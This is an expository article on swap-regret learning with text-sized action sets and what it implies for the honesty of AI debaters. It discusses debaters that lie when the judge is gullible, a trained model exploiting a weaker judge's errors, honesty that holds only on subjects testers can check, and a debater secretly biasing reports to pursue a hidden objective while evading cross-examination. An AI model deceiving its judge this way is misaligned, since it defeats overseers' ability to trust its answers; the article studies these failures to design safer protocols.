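# Swap regret with very large action sets, and what it implies for the honesty of text-generating policies

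## What kind of game and learning is meant?

Swap regret is a measure from the theory of repeated games. It compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by applying one fixed substitution rule to its choices, such as "wherever I played A, play B instead". Researchers first developed the theory for players with a short list of options. In recent years they have extended it to players whose options are texts, which are far too numerous to list and some of which are true and others false. The usual example is AI debate.

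Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that a human cannot check unaided. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which each states an answer to a question. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of argument that the debaters chose to dispute, rather than survey every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

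The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim is true, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can; that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, comes close to such an equilibrium; and that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures. The hoped-for honesty is a property of equilibria, so much depends on what kind of equilibrium, if any, a learning procedure reaches. Regret is the standard tool for determining this.

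Researchers have since tested debate in experiments, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models acting as judges showed no reliable gain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors when it had no opponent. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, but only after the researchers had capped the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a cap, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

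### Debate as a repeated game

The training set-up of Kenton and colleagues is an example of the theory's repeated game. One copy of the model writes a solution to a question, another copy writes a critique, and the judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The model is then adjusted, and the process repeats with more questions.

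*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes such games as follows. Each round $t$ is one play of the game, here one debate, and there are $T$ rounds. In each round a debater chooses an action, which is one whole text from a finite set of $N$ texts. It normally draws this text at random from a mixed strategy $p_t$, which gives each text $a$ a probability $p_t(a)$. A language model's policy is the rule that gives such a distribution for every question. The payoff function $f_t$ gives each text the score between 0 and 1 that it would have earned in round $t$, given what the opponent did. The debater's expected payoff for the round is therefore $\sum_a p_t(a) f_t(a)$.

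This is a drastic simplification, because a real debate has several turns in which later statements answer earlier ones, whereas here each side makes a single choice. But $f_t$ may change arbitrarily from round to round, so it can represent a new question or an opponent who has improved. The formalism doesn't represent truth, so a false text that persuades the judge has a high $f_t$. Any link between payoff and honesty has to come from the judge and from the central claim about lying.

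### What the learner sees and whom it faces

Two features of the set-up determine how hard learning is. The first is feedback. With full feedback, the learner sees the whole function $f_t$ after the round, including the payoffs of texts it did not write. With bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the text it wrote. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) illustrates the difference with an investor and a doctor. The investor can look up the day's price of every share, including those not bought, whereas the doctor learns only how a patient responded to the treatment given.

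Debate training is much closer to the doctor's position, because a judge scores only the texts it is shown. Kenton and colleagues hold the earlier turns fixed and sample several alternative replies from the same point, which gives feedback on more than one text per round, but still on a tiny number compared with $N$.

The second feature is whether the opponent responds to the learner. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of payoff functions before play begins. Weather forecasting fits this case, because forecasts don't affect the weather. An adaptive adversary, such as a second debater that is also in training, chooses each payoff function in light of the learner's earlier play. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that if the learner's probabilities depend only on the opponent's past moves, and not on which actions the learner drew, then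 a regret bound that holds against every oblivious adversary also holds against every adaptive one.

Regret evaluates the learner's alternative against the moves the opponent actually made. The bound therefore does not account for how the opponent would have responded if the learner had argued differently from the start.

### External regret

The simplest form of regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. External regret is

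$$\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a)\;-\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{b} p_t(b)\,f_t(b).$$

The first term is the average payoff the debater would have earned by submitting the best single text, chosen in hindsight, in every round. The second is the debater's average payoff, in expectation over its own draws. An external regret of 0.1 means that some fixed text would have earned a tenth of a point more per round on average. This standard is most demanding when the debaters argue the same question repeatedly. If the question changes every round, hardly any single text does well throughout, so beating the best one is a modest achievement.

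A learner that never randomises can fail even this test. Hartline (2026) shows why in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. An adversary that can predict the learner's choice assigns payoff 0 to that action and payoff 1 to all the others, so the learner earns nothing. But at least one action was chosen in no more than half the rounds, and always playing it would have earned at least 1/2 per round on average. The learner's average regret is therefore at least 1/2, however long play continues.

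### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights, is the standard cure. It needs full feedback, and it works as follows.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, set $p_t(a)$ to the weight of $a$ divided by the sum of all weights, and draw an action from these probabilities.
3. Observe the payoff $f_t(a)$ of every action.
4. Multiply the weight of each action by $e^{\eta f_t(a)}$, where $\eta$ is a fixed positive number called the learning rate, and go back to step 2.

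With three texts and $\eta = \ln 2$, a payoff of 1 doubles a text's weight and a payoff of 0 leaves it unchanged. If only the first text wins in round one, the weights become 2, 1 and 1, and the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the first two texts would both have won in round two, the weights become 4, 2 and 1, and the first text's probability rises to 4/7. No weight ever reaches zero, so a text that starts badly can recover.

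The analysis follows a single quantity, the sum $W$ of all the weights, which starts at $N$. At the end $W$ is at least as large as the weight of the best action alone, which is $e^{\eta G}$ if $G$ is that action's total payoff. So $\ln W$ has grown by at least $\eta G - \ln N$. It also cannot have grown by much unless the learner was earning. An inequality due to Hoeffding shows that in each round $\ln W$ rises by at most $\eta$ times the learner's expected payoff, plus $\eta^2/8$. Put the two facts together, divide by $\eta$, and the total regret over $T$ rounds comes out at no more than

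$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small learning rate makes the first term large, because good actions rise too slowly. A large one inflates the second, because the learner chases noise. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and dividing by $T$ gives the bound on external regret per round:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call this essentially unimprovable. The case where a fair coin decides every payoff shows why. No learner can then expect more than 1/2 per round, but the luckiest of $N$ actions will have done better by chance. For large $N$ and much larger $T$, its lead per round is about $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, where the logarithm comes from comparing the learner with the luckiest of many actions.

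### A worked example with texts

Suppose that a debater writes texts of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $100{,}000^{1{,}000}$ such texts, so $N=10^{5000}$. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 11,513. To bring external regret down to 0.1, Hedge needs

$$T=\frac{\ln N}{2\times 0.1^2}=\frac{11{,}513}{0.02}\approx 576{,}000$$

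rounds with full feedback. That is a lot of debates, but it is a number one can write out, and it has lost almost all trace of the $10^{5000}$. Making the texts one token longer multiplies the number of actions by 100,000 and adds about 576 rounds. Accuracy costs more. Halving the target to 0.05 quadruples the count to about 2.3 million.

So few rounds can sort through so many texts because a winning text's weight grows exponentially, and the number of rounds it needs is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it must grow. At these settings the learning rate is 0.4, so a text that wins multiplies its weight by about 1.5. Suppose one text starts with probability $10^{-5000}$ and wins every round while all the others lose. After some 28,800 rounds its weight equals that of all the other texts combined, and a few rounds later the debater writes almost nothing else.

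The count includes only rounds, not computation. Hedge, if implemented literally, keeps a separate weight for each of the $10^{5000}$ texts and updates all of them after every debate, which no computer could do. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming a procedure that can find the best text for a given history.

Doing without full feedback is just as hard. EXP3, the bandit version of Hedge, estimates the missing payoffs. It divides the observed payoff by the probability of choosing the text that earned it, and enters zero for every other text. These estimates are right on average but very noisy, and Seldin shows that they add a factor of $\sqrt{N}$ to the regret bound. For the texts above, a guarantee of 0.1 would then take about $10^{5006}$ rounds. No cleverer method removes the dependence on $N$, because an adversary can hide one slightly better action among $N$ that otherwise look alike,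 and the learner can find it only by trying them out. With real texts, though, two versions of an argument that differ by a comma usually earn about the same payoff, and a language model that learns from one has learned something about the other. The theorem does not assume this, so any saving it brings lies outside the guarantee.

### Where low external regret leads

If both debaters keep their external regret low, the record of their joint play approaches what Hartline and Chen and colleagues define as a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play in which no player gains by committing to one fixed action. This definition leaves out gains that depend on a player's own draw. For example, if two players of rock-paper-scissors cycle together through rock, paper and scissors, neither could improve on their ties with a fixed move, but either could win every round by replacing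 rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Swap regret counts this kind of gain, and a correlated equilibrium excludes it.

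## What does low swap regret say about a debater who argues the truth?

A remap is a fixed rule $\phi$ that replaces each text $a$ with a text $\phi(a)$ wherever the debater played $a$. It may leave some texts as they are. Swap regret is the average gain per round from the best remap, chosen in hindsight:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a} p_t(a)\,\bigl[f_t(\phi(a))-f_t(a)\bigr].$$

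If $\phi$ must map every text to the same text, the formula reduces to external regret. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour count $N$ of these constant remaps for $N$ actions, $N(N-1)$ remaps that replace one action and leave the rest unchanged, and $N^N$ remaps in total. With three actions, the counts are 3, 6 and 27. Swap regret considers all $N^N$ remaps, so it is never smaller than external regret.

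Finding the best remap does not mean trying all $N^N$, because the best substitute for one text does not depend on the substitutes for the others. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, therefore also write swap regret as a sum over actions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{a}\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a)\,\bigl[f_t(b)-f_t(a)\bigr].$$

Let $m(a)$ be the average probability with which the debater played text $a$. Let $r(a)$ be the average gain from the best substitute for $a$, with each round weighted in proportion to the probability of $a$ in that round. Swap regret is then $\sum_a m(a)\,r(a)$. No term is negative, because replacing a text with itself gains nothing. If swap regret is at most $\epsilon$, then every text $a$ satisfies $r(a)\le \epsilon/m(a)$.

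Low swap regret limits how much better any other text could have done over the rounds in which the debater played a given text. The limit is looser for texts played less often. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a text played in half of all rounds can fall short of its best substitute by at most 0.02 per round on average. For a text played in one round in a hundred, the shortfall can be a full point, so the limit doesn't restrict it.

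The formula uses the probabilities $p_t$ rather than the texts the debater drew, so its full name is distributional swap regret. With $10^{5000}$ possible texts, a debater that spreads its probability widely may never draw the same text twice, and in any single round some other text would almost always have scored better. If the formula used the drawn texts, even a very good debater would have high swap regret.

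Hartline gives an intuition for why the standard is reasonable. A learner that changes its action from round to round reveals that it had some information relevant to its payoff. Vanishing swap regret means it made full use of the information its choices revealed.

### Correlated equilibrium

The equilibrium concept that matches swap regret is correlated equilibrium, which Aumann (1974) introduced in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, explain it with an umpire. The umpire draws a combination of actions from a distribution that all players know, and tells each player only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by applying any remap to the umpire's recommendations while the others follow theirs. In an $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium, no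 remap gains a player more than $\epsilon$.

The game of chicken shows how this works. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, both get 0. If one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both swerve, both get 6. The umpire picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both swerve, only the first dares, or only the second dares. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so daring earns 7 and swerving earns 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to dare or swerve, so swerving earns 4 on average and daring earns 3.5. Each driver does best to obey if the other does, although their actions are not independent.

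In repeated play, the record of past rounds can serve as the umpire if a past round is picked at random and each debater is told which text it played there. Blum and Mansour prove that if every player has swap regret of at most $\epsilon$, the record is an $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium. The converse also holds. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, prove that play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if, for every pair of actions, each player's regret for not having played the second whenever it played the first goes to zero.

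Suppose each player forecasts the opponent's next move and plays a best reply to the forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if the opponent makes a move in about 30% of the rounds where the forecaster gave that move a probability of 30%, and likewise for every other probability. Foster and Vohra prove that if both players are calibrated, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. This is because in every round where a debater played a text $a$, $a$ was a best reply to the forecast. By calibration, the opponent's actual moves over those rounds match the average of the forecasts, and a text that is best against each of several forecasts is also best against their average. So no other text would have done better over those rounds, which is the condition for zero swap regret.

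Foster and Vohra's theorem requires players to break the same tie in the same way every time. Without this condition, players with calibrated forecasts can still do badly in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and the first player wins if the coins match. Suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, so heads and tails look equally good to them, and both break the tie by showing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first player wins every round. The second could have won every round by showing the opposite side each time.

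### Truth, falsehood and hedge

The same thing can happen in a debate. Suppose a debater has three lines of argument: the truth T, a falsehood L, and a hedge H that commits to neither. The opponent makes each of three moves equally often, and the debater answers move 1 with T, move 2 with L and move 3 with H.

| Opponent's move | Payoff of T | Payoff of L | Payoff of H | Debater plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
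| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | T, earns 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | L, earns 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | H, earns 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Playing any one line of argument throughout would have averaged 0.5, the same as the debater's actual average, so its external regret is zero. But the remap that replaces T with L, L with H and H with T would have earned 1 in every round, a gain of 0.5. No remap can do better, so swap regret is 0.5. Replacing only T with L would have gained 0.5 in a third of the rounds, an average of 1/6 per round.

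This is the earlier rock-paper-scissors game with the moves renamed. If moves 1, 2 and 3 are the opponent's own T, L and H, then matching choices draw, the falsehood beats the truth, the hedge beats the falsehood, and the truth beats the hedge. A judge might prefer a simple falsehood to a complicated truth, find the falsehood overconfident beside a hedge, and find the hedge evasive beside a plain truth. Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider, in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, note that in the game's only correlated equilibrium, both players choose independently, with probability 1/3 for each option.

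The debater in the table argues the truth in a third of the rounds, and in the correlated equilibrium it does so with probability 1/3. Removing its swap regret breaks up the pattern of ties but does not change how often it argues the truth, because these payoffs do not favour the truth.

### Frequencies and joint play in zero-sum games

The two payoffs in this example always add up to 1, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. In such games, low external regret already gives us part of what we want. In *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, MacQueen (2023) considers joint play in which neither player could gain more than $\epsilon$ by committing to a fixed action. MacQueen proves that if each player instead draws actions independently, with the same overall frequencies as before, neither could gain more than $2\epsilon$ by changing strategy.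 Those frequencies therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses the fact that a player who commits to a fixed action ignores its own draws, so its payoff depends only on how often the opponent makes each move. This accounts for one $\epsilon$. The other $\epsilon$ arises because the payoff from independent draws can differ by up to $\epsilon$ from the payoff in the actual joint play.

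In the table, both players use each option a third of the time, which is optimal in rock-paper-scissors. The only remaining opportunity to gain comes from how their choices coincide. Hartline's observation that Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same in two-player zero-sum games holds for each player's frequencies and payoffs, but the table shows that it doesn't hold for how often each pair of choices occurs.

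Low swap regret gives a stronger guarantee in self-play. Paes Leme and colleagues consider symmetric zero-sum games, where both players have the same options and trading places trades the payoffs. They prove that in almost all such games, two identical learners with vanishing swap regret play close to a Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Identical copies always hold the same mixed strategy, so if that strategy changes over time, their choices are correlated across the record of play. In almost all of these games, the only correlated equilibrium has independent choices, so the shared strategy must stay close to the Nash equilibrium in nearly all rounds.

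In their plots of rock-paper-scissors over 10,000 steps, two copies of Hedge average out to the equilibrium but never settle there, while two copies of Blum and Mansour's swap-regret algorithm settle there. The theorem fails if the copies start from different strategies or the game is asymmetric. Kenton and colleagues' training is asymmetric in this sense because it uses a solver and a critic.

### How much dishonesty a given regret allows

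Bounding how often the debater lies requires an assumption about the judge. Suppose every dishonest text $d$ has an honest counterpart $h(d)$, for example the same argument with the false statement corrected. Suppose also that replacing $d$ with $h(d)$ would have gained the debater at least $g$ on average over the rounds in which it played $d$. Let $w$ be the total probability the debater puts on dishonest texts, averaged over all rounds.

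Consider the remap that replaces every dishonest text by its counterpart and leaves honest texts alone. It gains at least $g$ on a share $w$ of the play, so at least $gw$ per round. The best remap gains no less, and swap regret is at most $\epsilon$. Hence $gw\le\epsilon$, or

$$w\le\frac{\epsilon}{g}.$$

If honest texts won 60% of debates and their dishonest versions won 40%, $g$ would be 0.2. Swap regret of 0.1 would then allow up to 50% dishonest play, and swap regret of 0.01 would allow up to 5%. At 0.2 or above, the bound rules nothing out. Swap regret that seems low in terms of payoffs can therefore still allow frequent dishonesty, and with very many actions each reduction in $\epsilon$ is hard to achieve. The bound also doesn't restrict which debates the dishonest play occurs in, so the 5% could be all the debates on one important subject.

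Blum and Mansour prove this bound under the stronger assumption that the better action wins by the margin $g$ against every possible move by the opponent. The derivation above uses only the average gain over the rounds in question.

The paper also remarks that low external regret alone gives no such bound. Suppose a debater has two honest texts, A and B, and a dishonest version of each. A earns 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.3 in even rounds, while B earns 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. Each dishonest version always earns 0.2 less than its original. The debater plays the dishonest A in odd rounds and the dishonest B in even rounds, earning 0.7 each time. No fixed text averages more than 0.6, so the debater's external regret is negative even though it lies in every round. It gains more by switching texts at the right times than it loses by lying. Its swap regret is 0.2, because replacing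 each dishonest text with its honest version would earn 0.2 more per round.

In a zero-sum game, this debater can do well only because its opponent plays badly. The opponent earned 0.3 per round and would have earned 0.6 by repeating its odd-round move in every round. When both debaters in a zero-sum game have external regret of at most $\epsilon$, MacQueen's theorem does limit dishonest play. Suppose that lies make up a share $w$ of a debater's play, and that their honest counterparts beat them by $g$ against the opponent's overall frequencies. Replacing the lies gains at least $gw$, and no change of strategy gains more than $2\epsilon$, so $w$ is at most $2\epsilon/g$. For a single question argued repeatedly, this is an easier route to honesty than low swap regret. Holding dishonest play to 5% at $g=0.2$ takes $\epsilon=0.005$, which requires about 230 million rounds with full feedback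 by the earlier count for Hedge with texts of 1,000 tokens.

That easier bound holds only if both debaters learn well and their payoffs sum to a constant. Penalizing only one debater for length would break the second condition. The bound from swap regret applies to a single debater, in any game and against any opponent.

Both bounds are limited because an action is only a text, so a remap cannot depend on the question that prompted it. The answer "Yes, the bridge is safe" may be true of one bridge and false of another, and no remap can correct it in one debate while leaving it unchanged in the other. Longer texts usually make clear what they are about, so a remap can treat each question separately, and the assumption about honest counterparts becomes much easier to meet.

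### When the judge is fooled

The derivation of $\epsilon/g$ does not depend on the texts being false, so the bound can also limit honest play. Suppose the judge is easily misled, and replacing each honest text with a dishonest one would gain at least $g$ on average over the rounds in which the debater played it. Then the debater is honest in at most a fraction $\epsilon/g$ of rounds. With $g=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, it must lie at least 95% of the time, and a lower swap regret $\epsilon$ would raise that minimum.

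So the guarantee passes the judge's preferences on to the debater, whatever they are. Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which amounts to saying that $g$ favours honesty, at least against a capable opponent. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues and of Carro, Mester and colleagues suggest that this varies with the judge and with whether the debater has an opponent.

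If a judge is competent on some subjects and gullible on others, and the texts reveal their subject, a debater with very low swap regret will be honest where the judge is competent and dishonest on the rest. People who test the debater only on questions they can check themselves will find it honest, and will learn little about how it behaves on other questions. Its honesty varies because it has found the best reply to the judge on each subject, not because it has a hidden motive.

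### True arguments that score equally

If two texts always earn the same payoff, replacing one with the other gains nothing, so low swap regret doesn't constrain which one the debater chooses. This matters even if both texts are true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what a debater can do with this freedom. In its framework, an agent has a task objective, here winning the debate, and may also have a latent objective, which is some other effect of the exchange on the judge. The concern is that an agent could pursue the latent objective while keeping its task performance acceptable.

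In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants the judge to believe that poor maintenance caused the damage can prove the bridge is unsafe by choosing true evidence that points to that cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes away with a belief about the cause, which nobody debated.

Holland and colleagues work this out for debate with cross-examination, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater claims that a long computation, some of whose steps may be human judgements, answers yes with probability at least 2/3. At each step, this debater reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, and a random number then determines the bit. The cross-examiner may stop the debate at any step and dispute the report. The judge then samples only that step and rules against the first debater if the report is off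 by $1/(4d)$ or more, where $d$ is at least 150 and is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors. If the cross-examiner never intervenes, the last bit decides the debate.

An honest debater estimates each probability by sampling and reports the estimate. Holland and colleagues study a debater that adds a small amount $\Delta$ to every report if some hidden hypothesis is true and subtracts $\Delta$ if it is false. They prove two results about the tradeoff between winning and disclosing, neither of which involves an experiment with trained models.

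- If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$ and the cross-examiner is honest, the chance of winning barely changes. The bounds they give for the biased and the unbiased debater are the same, and they span less than 0.03.
- The information that the transcript reveals about the hidden hypothesis grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2$ times the number of steps, until little remains to reveal.

The square appears because it takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tosses to notice that a coin is biased by $\Delta$. For $d=150$, the debater can shift its reports by up to 1/2400, so the hypothesis becomes readable after on the order of $2{,}400^2$ steps, or nearly 6 million. That is a long debate, but the protocol is meant for computations too long for the judge to follow.

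The remap that removes the bias gains less than 0.03 per debate. With an accuracy target of 0.1, or even 0.03, the bound $\epsilon/g$ is above 100%, so the debater could bias every report and still meet the target.

Holland and colleagues change the payoffs to fix this, letting the cross-examiner also challenge a persistent drift, meaning an average deviation in one direction over the last $W$ steps. Random errors largely cancel over a long window but a deliberate bias does not, so the judge can use a threshold smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{W}$. They prove that when the debater's claim is true and the cross-examiner is honest, an unbiased debater wins with probability at least 3/5, while one with a bias of $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ or more wins with probability at most 1/150. The window must be longer than 256 steps to catch biases that the original check misses.

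Under the new rule, biased reporting scores at least 0.59 lower than unbiased reporting, so low swap regret now limits this bias. A debater with swap regret of 0.1 can use such a bias in at most 17% of its play, and one with 0.01 in under 2%. Biases too small for the window to detect still go unpenalized, and longer windows mean more work for the judge. The method also requires each report to have a correct value that the judge can check it against, which the choice between two true pieces of evidence about a bridge does not have.

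## Why did earlier methods need at least as many rounds as actions?

Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, note that every earlier method they knew of needed more rounds than there were actions to reduce swap regret. The standard method, from Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* (2007), combines learners with low external regret, such as copies of Hedge, into one learner with low swap regret. It uses one learner for each action, and learner $i$ learns what the debater should play in place of action $i$.

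### The Blum–Mansour reduction

Each round has four steps.

1. Every copy $i$ recommends a distribution $q_i$ over all $N$ actions. These distributions form the rows of an $N\times N$ matrix $Q$.
2. The debater finds a distribution $p$ that satisfies $p=pQ$, known as a stationary distribution of $Q$. At least one always exists.
3. The debater draws an action from $p$ and observes the payoff $f(a)$ of every action.
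4. Copy $i$ receives the payoffs $p(i)f(a)$, which are the true payoffs scaled down by the probability of action $i$, and updates its weights.

Take the truth T, the falsehood L and the hedge H from the earlier example, and suppose that the three copies recommend the following.

| | T | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy for T | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Copy for L | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Copy for H | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

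The last column requires $p(H)=0.1\,p(T)+0.1\,p(L)+0.4\,p(H)$. Since $p(T)$ and $p(L)$ add up to $1-p(H)$, this simplifies to $0.7\,p(H)=0.1$, so $p(H)=1/7$. The first column then gives $p(T)=5/14$, which leaves $7/14$ for L. The debater therefore plays T, L and H with probabilities 5/14, 7/14 and 2/14.

Because $p=pQ$, drawing an action from $p$ is equivalent to drawing a copy from $p$ and then an action from that copy's recommendation. The debater's payoff therefore splits exactly among the copies. If T would earn 0.5 in this round, L would earn 1 and H would earn 0, the debater's expected payoff is $9.5/14$. The recommendation of the copy for T is worth $0.6\times0.5+0.3\times1=0.6$, which becomes $3/14$ when multiplied by the probability of drawing that copy. The other two copies earn $5.6/14$ and $0.9/14$, bringing the total to $9.5/14$.

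### Why this bounds swap regret

Let $R_i$ be copy $i$'s total external regret on its scaled payoffs. By definition, no fixed action $b$ would have earned more than $R_i$ above what the copy earned:

$$\sum_t p_t(i)\sum_a q_{t,i}(a)f_t(a)\;\ge\;\sum_t p_t(i)f_t(b)-R_i.$$

This holds for every $b$, so it holds for $b=\phi(i)$, where $\phi$ is any remap. Now add up the inequalities for all $N$ copies. The left side becomes the debater's own total payoff, because the copies' payoffs add up to it in every round. The right side becomes the payoff of the remapped play, minus the sum of the $R_i$:

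$$\sum_t\sum_a p_t(a)f_t(a)\;\ge\;\sum_t\sum_i p_t(i)f_t(\phi(i))-\sum_i R_i.$$

So no remap would have gained more than $\sum_i R_i$ in total.

If each copy had the full regret of Hedge over $T$ rounds, this sum would be $N$ times Hedge's regret, and reaching a given accuracy would take $N^2$ times as many rounds. But the probabilities $p_t(i)$ that scale the payoffs add up to 1 in each round, so they cannot all be large. In the earlier analysis of Hedge, total regret was at most $\ln N/\eta$ plus $\eta/8$ for every round. Scaling the payoffs by $p_t(i)$ shrinks the $\eta/8$ to $\eta\,p_t(i)^2/8$, and over all copies these terms add up to at most $\eta/8$. Total swap regret is then at most

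$$\frac{N\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With the best choice of $\eta$, swap regret per round is at most $\sqrt{N\ln N/(2T)}$, and an accuracy target of $\epsilon$ takes

$$T=\frac{N\ln N}{2\epsilon^2}$$

rounds. Blum and Mansour obtain the same order, $N\log N/\epsilon^2$, by a slightly different calculation. This is $N$ times the count for external regret. With 1,000 actions and a target of 0.1, Hedge reaches low external regret in about 345 rounds, and the reduction reaches low swap regret in about 345,000.

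*A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* (Ito, 2020) gives a variant that makes the extra factor easier to understand. In each round, the variant draws one copy from $p$, and only that copy receives feedback. Over $T$ rounds, each of the $N$ copies therefore learns from $T/N$ rounds on average, and the copies don't share what they learn. If the copy for one text learns a winning argument, the copy for a text that differs by a comma has to learn it separately. With bandit feedback, the variant needs on the order of $N^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds.

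Stoltz and Lugosi (2005) independently found another reduction. It uses a single external-regret learner whose options are the remaps, and it too solves for a distribution that the recommended mixture of remaps leaves unchanged. There are $N^N$ remaps, and the number of rounds Hedge needs depends on the logarithm of the number of options. Since $\ln N^N=N\ln N$, this reduction needs the same number of rounds as before. It requires far more computation, on the order of $N^N$ steps according to Blum and Mansour.

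Both reductions allow for the worst possible opponent, but a debater in self-play faces another learner. In *Hedging in games* (2020), Chen and Peng study games in which every player runs Blum and Mansour's reduction with a version of Hedge that gives extra weight to the latest round. They prove that each player's probabilities then change slowly, which makes the players easier to learn against. For two players, this reduces the number of rounds needed for high accuracy to the order of $N\log N/\epsilon^{4/3}$, but the factor of $N$ remains.

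### Replacing only one action

One way to avoid the factor of $N$ is to ask for less. Internal regret considers only remaps that replace one action with one other and leave the rest unchanged:

$$\max_{a,b}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(a)\,\bigl[f_t(b)-f_t(a)\bigr].$$

Swap regret is the sum of the best gains for each action, and internal regret is the largest of those gains, so swap regret can be up to $N$ times larger. In the earlier example with the three actions T, L and H, swap regret was 1/2 and internal regret was 1/6, which is the maximum ratio of three. If either one is zero, so is the other. Many papers, including Blum and Mansour's, use "internal regret" loosely to mean swap regret.

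Internal regret considers only remaps that replace a single action with another. There are fewer than $N^2$ of these, and the logarithm of $N^2$ is twice that of $N$, so Stoltz and Lugosi's approach needs at most twice as many rounds for low internal regret as Hedge needs for low external regret. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a regret target of 0.1, that is at most about 1.15 million rounds.

With so many texts, however, the guarantee is very weak. Replacing one text with another can't gain more than the average probability the debater gave the original text. A debater that picks uniformly at random gives every text a probability of $1/N$, so its internal regret is at most $1/N$, whatever the payoffs. Peng and Rubinstein point out that if all players do this, their play is a $1/N$-approximate correlated equilibrium under the weaker definition that allows only one replacement. With $10^{5000}$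 texts, a debater can have internal regret of $10^{-5000}$ without learning anything. If one text earned 1 in every round and all the others earned 0, this debater's swap regret would be almost 1.

A debater can exploit this by rephrasing a lie, without writing random strings. Suppose it tells the same lie in 1,000 equally likely phrasings, and the truth would have won every debate. Its internal regret is at most 0.001, because internal regret counts only the gain from replacing a single phrasing, which it uses in a thousandth of the debates. If the lie always loses, its swap regret is 1. The method that Chen and colleagues built on their search procedure has the same weakness, because its guarantee is for internal regret.

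An algorithm that guarantees swap regret of $\epsilon$ by bounding internal regret must keep internal regret to at most $\epsilon/N$. By the same calculation, this takes about $N^2\ln N/\epsilon^2$ rounds, more than Blum and Mansour's reduction needs.

### Judging a learner by the texts it draws

Whether any method can avoid the factor of $N$ depends on how one measures swap regret. The version used so far is distributional: it weights each text by the probability the debater gave it. The alternative is realised swap regret, which uses the text $a_t$ that the debater actually drew:

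$$\max_\phi\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\bigl[f_t(\phi(a_t))-f_t(a_t)\bigr].$$

The two versions agree on average for a remap fixed in advance. But the maximum is over remaps chosen after the draws, so the best remap can do well partly because of chance in the draws.

A debater might never write the same string twice. A remap can then send each string to the best reply for its round, so realised swap regret is zero only if the debater played a best reply in every round. Blum and Mansour prove in their textbook chapter that no learner can guarantee anything close to such perfect play. Their adversary gives payoff 1 to the action the learner is least likely to play and 0 to all the others. The learner earns at most $1/N$ per round in expectation, while the best reply earns 1.

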